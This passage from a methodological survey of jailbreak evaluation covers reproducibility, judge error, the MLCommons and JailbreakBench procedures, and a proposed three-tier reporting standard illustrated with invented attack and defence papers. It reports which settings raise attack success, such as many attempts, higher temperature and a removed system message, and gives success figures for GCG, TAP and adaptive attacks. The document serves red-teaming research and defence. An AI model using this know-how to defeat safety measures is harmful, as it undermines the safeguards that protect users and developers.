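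Publishing an attack can make its result impossible to repeat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of GCG's prompts on GPT models fell to about 5% after their release, probably because of safety patches. For open models, it found differences of only 1 to 3 points between running a model locally and through a hosting service. Researchers also often withhold their prompts, which prevents others from checking them, so JailbreakBench archives prompts with their responses and verdicts.

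Once a provider retires a model snapshot, nobody outside the company can generate new responses from it. Researchers can still re-judge archived responses, which may settle a dispute about the judge but not one about the attack. All 30 matched tests in Jailbreak Foundry used closed models, and the results table lists most of them only as "GPT-4" or "GPT-4o". Future researchers may find these reproductions as hard to check as the original papers.

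### Good reproduction and large sensitivity

A matched re-run measures how much the rate varies when the known settings, including the system message, stay the same. The tests in earlier sections changed one of those settings at a time. An average gap of 6 points between matched runs is therefore consistent with much larger effects from individual settings, such as the 30-point drop when Beyer and colleagues removed a system message.

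Fang and colleagues' data show that an attack can come close to its published success rate in its original setting and still vary widely across models. After the matched tests, they ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten target models, using the same requests and the same judge. JAIL-CON-CIT had reached 90.6% on GPT-4o in its matched test, close to the published 92.0%, but in the wider test its rate ranged from 0% on gpt-oss-120b to 100% on Qwen3 14B. TAP reached 86% on GPT-4o in its matched test but never succeeded on GPT-5.1.

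The ranking of attack families also changed between models. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for those that try many variants. On GPT-5.1, the first family averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. A careful reproduction on GPT-4 would have confirmed a ranking that does not hold on GPT-5.1.

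## What should a robustness claim report?

Some researchers have proposed lists of what papers should disclose alongside an attack success rate, and others have built benchmarks that standardize the settings.

### Existing proposals

| Proposal | Settings | Attempts and budget | Judge | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Disclose | Match either the budget or the success rate | Several, with about 100 responses checked by hand | Over-refusal tests for defences |
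| Chouldechova and colleagues | Disclose as part of a threat model | Same number of attempts for both sides | Error rates for each target model and attack | Requests that really break the stated policy |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Disclose | Results at several budgets | Independent of the attack | Variation across complete runs |
| Maple, Kumar and Tapwal | List every configuration tested | – | – | Best rate, mean rate and Union Coverage |
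| Monteuuis and colleagues | Disclose the judge's temperature | – | State how many harmful verdicts a success needs | Confidence intervals |
| *JailbreakBench* | Fixed | Disclosed but not limited | One, fixed | Refusal rate on 100 harmless requests |
| MLCommons | Fixed, partly unpublished | One response per prompt | One group of models, with published error rates | Plain-request baseline |

A paper could fully follow some of these proposals and still be hard to interpret. For example, Monteuuis and colleagues' minimum checklist doesn't include the number of candidate prompts an attack may try, which was up to 10,000 in their Best-of-N runs.

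*JailbreakBench* fixes the requests, the system prompts, a temperature of 0, a limit of 150 tokens per response and the judge. It does not fix the attack, because an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. Its check for over-refusal is lenient, because the maintainers flag a defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. Llama 2 refuses over 60% of them without any defence.

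### The MLCommons procedure

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published the most complete fixed procedure in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues describe these steps:

1. **Target models.** They rank open-weight chat models by the previous month's downloads and take at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. This gave ten models, but changes at the hosting service reduced the number to eight.
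2. **Requests.** Twelve models answer about 12,000 public prompts. The team keeps prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then ranks them by how many models answered safely. Two reviewers pick 24 of the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264.
3. **Attack configurations.** The team tries several configurations of each published attack on about 15 other prompts and three models, and keeps the most successful ones.
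4. **Responses.** Each target model receives every request in plain form and in attacked form, with the same generation settings.
5. **Verdicts.** A group of language models looks for a refusal and decodes any encoded text. It then scores the response from 0 to 2 for treating the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 for practical help. In nine of the 11 categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe.
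6. **Human labels.** The team compares the automated verdicts with human labels on 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 of these, and one person labelled the rest.
7. **Scores.** The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. Each model also gets a grade, which mostly depends on how its unsafe-response rate compares with that of a fixed reference model.

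Choosing configurations on separate prompts keeps lucky results out of the final rate. The plain-request baseline shows how much the attacks add. The average gap was 7.57 percentage points.

The judge is the weakest part. On the labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The usual correction for judge error therefore gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

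The 1.56% baseline for violent crime is also only three responses out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models). MLCommons withheld results for single models in single categories because it decided they need margins of error and couldn't yet calculate adequate ones.

One of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate one attack and to select configurations. The team noticed this overlap only after the test and disclosed that the gap reported for this model may be too large.

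### Official guidance and the 2019 checklist

Official guidance on AI evaluation mostly doesn't address jailbreaks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. The guide's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes that includes the UK AI Security Institute, published a best-practice document in July. The document excludes red-team testing, even automated tests of refusals, and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

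A statistical report from NIST is more useful here, although its examples are ability tests. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate both how hard each question is and how good each model is. Jailbreak data have the same structure, since jailbreaks succeed much more easily on some requests than on others.

Conferences have more power to enforce a rule because they can reject papers. NeurIPS and ICLR have general reproducibility guidelines, but Beyer and colleagues want mandatory ones for each subfield. They expect authors to take general rules less seriously when some of them don't fit their work.

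Researchers on image models went through a similar process. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observed that other researchers quickly found faults in the evaluations of most proposed defences, and offered authors and reviewers a checklist for avoiding the most common errors. Its items include defining what the attacker may do and testing adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then showed that thirteen published defences could be broken even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks.

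### Where the proposals disagree

Papers should report the temperature they used for the target model. *JailbreakBench* sets it to 0, while Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to sample responses as a deployed model would, which is a different test. Monteuuis and colleagues write in their results that papers need not report the temperature, but their final checklist calls reporting it good practice.

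Papers should report both target calls and computation, including preparation, and say which one they held equal across attacks. He et al. give every attack the same number of target calls, but Nguyen et al. object that equal calls don't mean equal computation. Beyer et al. accept comparisons that control for any one of calls, time, money or FLOPs. Call counts can also leave out preparation. *JailbreakBench* reports that a random-search attack averaged two queries per request on Vicuna, but this excludes the queries used to build the attack's prompt template and starting suffix.

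**Number of judges.** Beyer and colleagues recommend several judges because running them takes little compute compared with running attacks. *JailbreakBench* uses a single judge and bars submitted attacks from using it, so that attacks can't be optimized to fool it. If a second judge disagrees with the first, the result is uncertain, but the disagreement doesn't show which verdict is right. Using one main judge, a second judge as a check and some human labels would identify uncertain results and help determine which verdicts are right.

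### A standard in three tiers

The following standard is this reference's own proposal and combines parts of the ones above. Each tier includes the tiers before it. The right-hand columns give the measured effects that justify each item.

**Tier 1: disclosure**

| Report | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot or source of the weights, and precision | The same attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and 16.1% on a later one |
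| System prompt, chat template and any target string | Removing the system message cost GCG 30 points, and one missing token cost it 28 |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p, response limit and reasoning effort | Best-of-49 rates rose with temperature even where one-shot rates barely moved |
| Attempts per request, and the rule for combining them | Plain requests to Llama 2 went from 0% with one attempt to about 42% with 100 |
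| Steps, parallel searches, stopping rule and helper-model calls | A new budget and search structure turned a 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit |
| Judge version, prompt, temperature and cutoff | Rewording one judge's prompt moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 24 points |
| List of requests, and how the researchers chose them | In one benchmark, only one of ten "political" requests clearly broke the policy |
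| Every attack configuration tried | One attack's best rate was 81% and its mean 15.9% |
| Software versions and dates of testing | Only half of 24 benchmark repositories ran as downloaded |

**Tier 2: controls**

| Add | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Plain requests with the same attempts and judge | Repeated plain requests reached 83%, close to the 88% of the best of 17 attacks |
| Human labels for each attack and target model | Translation scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another |
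| Confidence intervals and paired comparisons | Two rates near 50%, each from 100 separate requests, must differ by about 14 points to exclude zero |
| For defences, refusals of harmless requests under the same settings | LAT cut the share of harmless prompts answered from 66% to 44% |
| For defences, an adaptive attack | The rate against Circuit Breakers rose from 8% to 100% |

**Tier 3: sensitivity tests**

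| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 went from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200 |
| Judge, using the saved responses | Two common judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks |
| System prompt | Removing it cost GCG 30 points, while a safety prompt made some attacks stronger |
| Temperature, for best-of-K rates | Best-of-49 rates rose with it |
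| Tuning of rival attacks | Tuned GCG matched the best of its untuned successors |
| For defences, a longer attack and a different kind of attack | The rate against LAT rose from 10% to 94% in a later test with a new kind of attack |

Chat templates and precision appear only in the first tier because their measured effects, 8 and 6 points, could be due to chance. But if an attack forces a target string, researchers should also check the tokens.

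The human labels must come from the study's own responses, or they may be as hard to use as MLCommons' error rates. Because a random sample may contain few successes, it is better for a one-shot rate to label 50 responses that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. If R is the judge's success rate, a the share of accepted responses that people confirm, and b the share of rejected ones that people count as successes, then

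estimated true rate = R × a + (1 − R) × b

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of responses, and people check 50 accepted and 50 rejected responses. They find 35 successes among the accepted responses and one among the rejected ones. The estimated success rate is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 15.6%. For a best-of-K rate, people can check the accepted responses as described earlier.

### An invented attack paper

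Imagine a paper that introduces an attack called Lantern. Its abstract reports that Lantern succeeds on 84% of requests and an older attack on 22%, but Lantern was allowed 20 attempts per request and the older attack only one.

Under Tier 1, the paper would identify the target as an open model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit weights, and link to the exact file. The model runs with its developer's system prompt and chat template at temperature 0.8, and finishes every response. The researchers drew 200 requests at random from HarmBench and published the list. They tried 12 configurations of each attack on 50 other requests. Each attempt uses one call to a helper model and one to the target, and a request counts as broken if any of its 20 responses succeeds. The paper names the judge, prints its prompt and gives the other settings in an appendix.

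For Tier 2, the researchers give all three methods 20 attempts and read the accepted responses.

| | 1 attempt, judge | 20 attempts, judge | 20 attempts, confirmed by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 31% | 84% | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| Older attack | 22% | 67% | 61% | 54% to 67% |
| Plain request | 6% | 46% | 38% | 32% to 45% |

Lantern's lead over the older attack is now 9 points instead of 62. Only Lantern succeeded on 34 requests and only the older attack on 16, so the paired 95% interval for the lead is 2 to 16 points. The confirmed rates are lower limits because nobody has read all the responses that the judge rejected.

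For Tier 3, the researchers repeat the 20-attempt test on 50 of the requests, changing one setting at a time. The rates are the judge's.

| Change | Lantern | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Second judge | 72% | 60% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 88% | 72% |
| No system message | 60% | 62% |

Lantern stays ahead when the judge or temperature changes, but not when the system prompt is removed. With 50 requests, the unpaired interval for the difference without the system prompt is about 19 points either way, so either attack could be stronger in that setting. The paper can claim that Lantern beats an equally tuned rival by about 9 points on this model, with 20 attempts and the developer's system prompt.

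### An invented defence paper

Imagine another paper, about a defence called Breakwater. Its abstract says that Breakwater cuts GCG's success rate from 37% to 2%.

The Tier 1 details would include the request list and a statement that none of the 200 test requests, or close copies of them, appeared in training. For Tier 2, the researchers would run the same attacks with the defence off and on, have people confirm the successes, and send 250 harmless requests with the same settings.

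| Test | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 250 steps, one response | 37% | 2% |
| GCG, 250 steps, 50 responses | 79% | 14% |
| Plain request, 50 attempts | 41% | 9% |
| Adaptive search, up to 500 queries | 96% | 58% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 16% |

The abstract's numbers were correct, but they came from the weakest attack in the table. Against the adaptive search, Breakwater stopped 80 attacks that had succeeded without it, while four succeeded only with it on. The net reduction in the attack success rate is 38 points, with a paired interval of 31 to 45. Breakwater also made the model refuse 15 more of the 250 harmless requests. Refusing the same share of all requests at random would have lowered the adaptive search's success rate only from 96% to about 90%, so the defence distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

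For Tier 3, the researchers run the adaptive search for longer on 50 of the requests. It succeeds on 30% after 100 queries, 58% after 500 and 76% after 2,000. They also try a different kind of attack, based on human-written role-play, which succeeds on 44%. They can claim that Breakwater makes attacks harder and increases over-refusal only modestly, but not that it would stop an attacker with thousands of queries, because the search's success rate was still rising when the test ended.

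### Objections

The most practical objection is that attacks on language models take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets let academic groups try ideas quickly. They cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on an ability test with over 15,000, though this doesn't show that the same works for jailbreaks.

Much of the standard, however, takes little work or computation. Disclosure needs no new experiments, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal note that authors have often run several configurations already. The plain-request baseline for Lantern takes 4,000 responses. By the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, generating them takes about as much computation as 46 GCG steps, which is less than a tenth of a default GCG run on one request. Human labels take more work. In the Lantern example, the judge counted 394 requests as broken across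 the three methods, so people would have to read at least 394 responses, which would take between six and seven hours at a minute each.

Adaptive attacks and sensitivity tests require the most resources. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small development set for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for main claims. They recognise that reviewers might accept results on the development set as sufficient. Labelling papers by tier could reduce this risk, because a small laboratory could publish a Tier 1 result without implying that it had done more.

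Another objection is that authors may fill in a checklist without thinking. The thirteen image defences show that this is a serious concern, since papers that truthfully reported testing an adaptive attack still proposed defences that soon failed. Under the proposed standard, authors report numbers instead of ticking boxes, so readers can more easily spot a weak test, such as an attack that had only ten steps or barely beat the plain request. But no form can make authors search hard for attacks that break their own defences. Other researchers have to do that, and they need access to the work. The researchers who broke the thirteen defences could get the source code for every one, whereas official code was accessible for only 44% of the papers on jailbreaks and related topics in the review described earlier.

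Some researchers might also argue that the field is doing well enough without a standard. Beyer and colleagues mention that image generation advanced quickly despite criticised metrics. The argument is fair for research progress, because a flawed metric can still detect large improvements, but it is weaker for safety claims, where a company may need to know whether an attack succeeds 2% or 40% of the time.

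A standard could also lock a changing field into outdated settings. If everyone had adopted *JailbreakBench*'s limit of 150 tokens, tests of reasoning models might often end before the answer. But changing a standard makes old and new results hard to compare. MLCommons' average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so MLCommons warns against reading this as an improvement in safety. A standard that requires disclosure stays useful longer than one that fixes values, because researchers can still choose their own temperature and judge. Maintainers of benchmarks that do fix values can publish numbered versions and run a few models on both the old and the new one. The source text of the 2019 checklist was put online, and other researchers were invited to improve it.

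The hardest objection is to publishing working attacks. *JailbreakBench* publishes its prompts and responses, arguing that most attack code is already public, that search engines can find most of the harmful information, and that defenders can train on the prompts. It shared the results with leading AI companies before release. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and code because they could help attackers, and because developers could train on them and raise their models' scores without making the models safer. It also withholds the judge's models and prompts, which means outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

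A compromise between these two positions would give readers most of what they need. Researchers could publish a table with one row per attempt, listing the request number, attack, configuration, seed and each judge's verdict, but omitting the prompts and responses. Anyone could then calculate one-shot and best-of-K rates, Union Coverage and paired tests. The table would give an attacker little help, though for the most dangerous categories, even a list of which attacks work on which models may reveal too much. MLCommons expects to publish results on weapons of mass harm only as averages over all the models it tests.

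Checking the judge still requires the responses. Researchers could keep these in a secure archive and let approved reviewers read them, as MLCommons does. This works only if independent people get access. By the time of publication, the only outside review of the MLCommons attack code was by one of its own member organisations.
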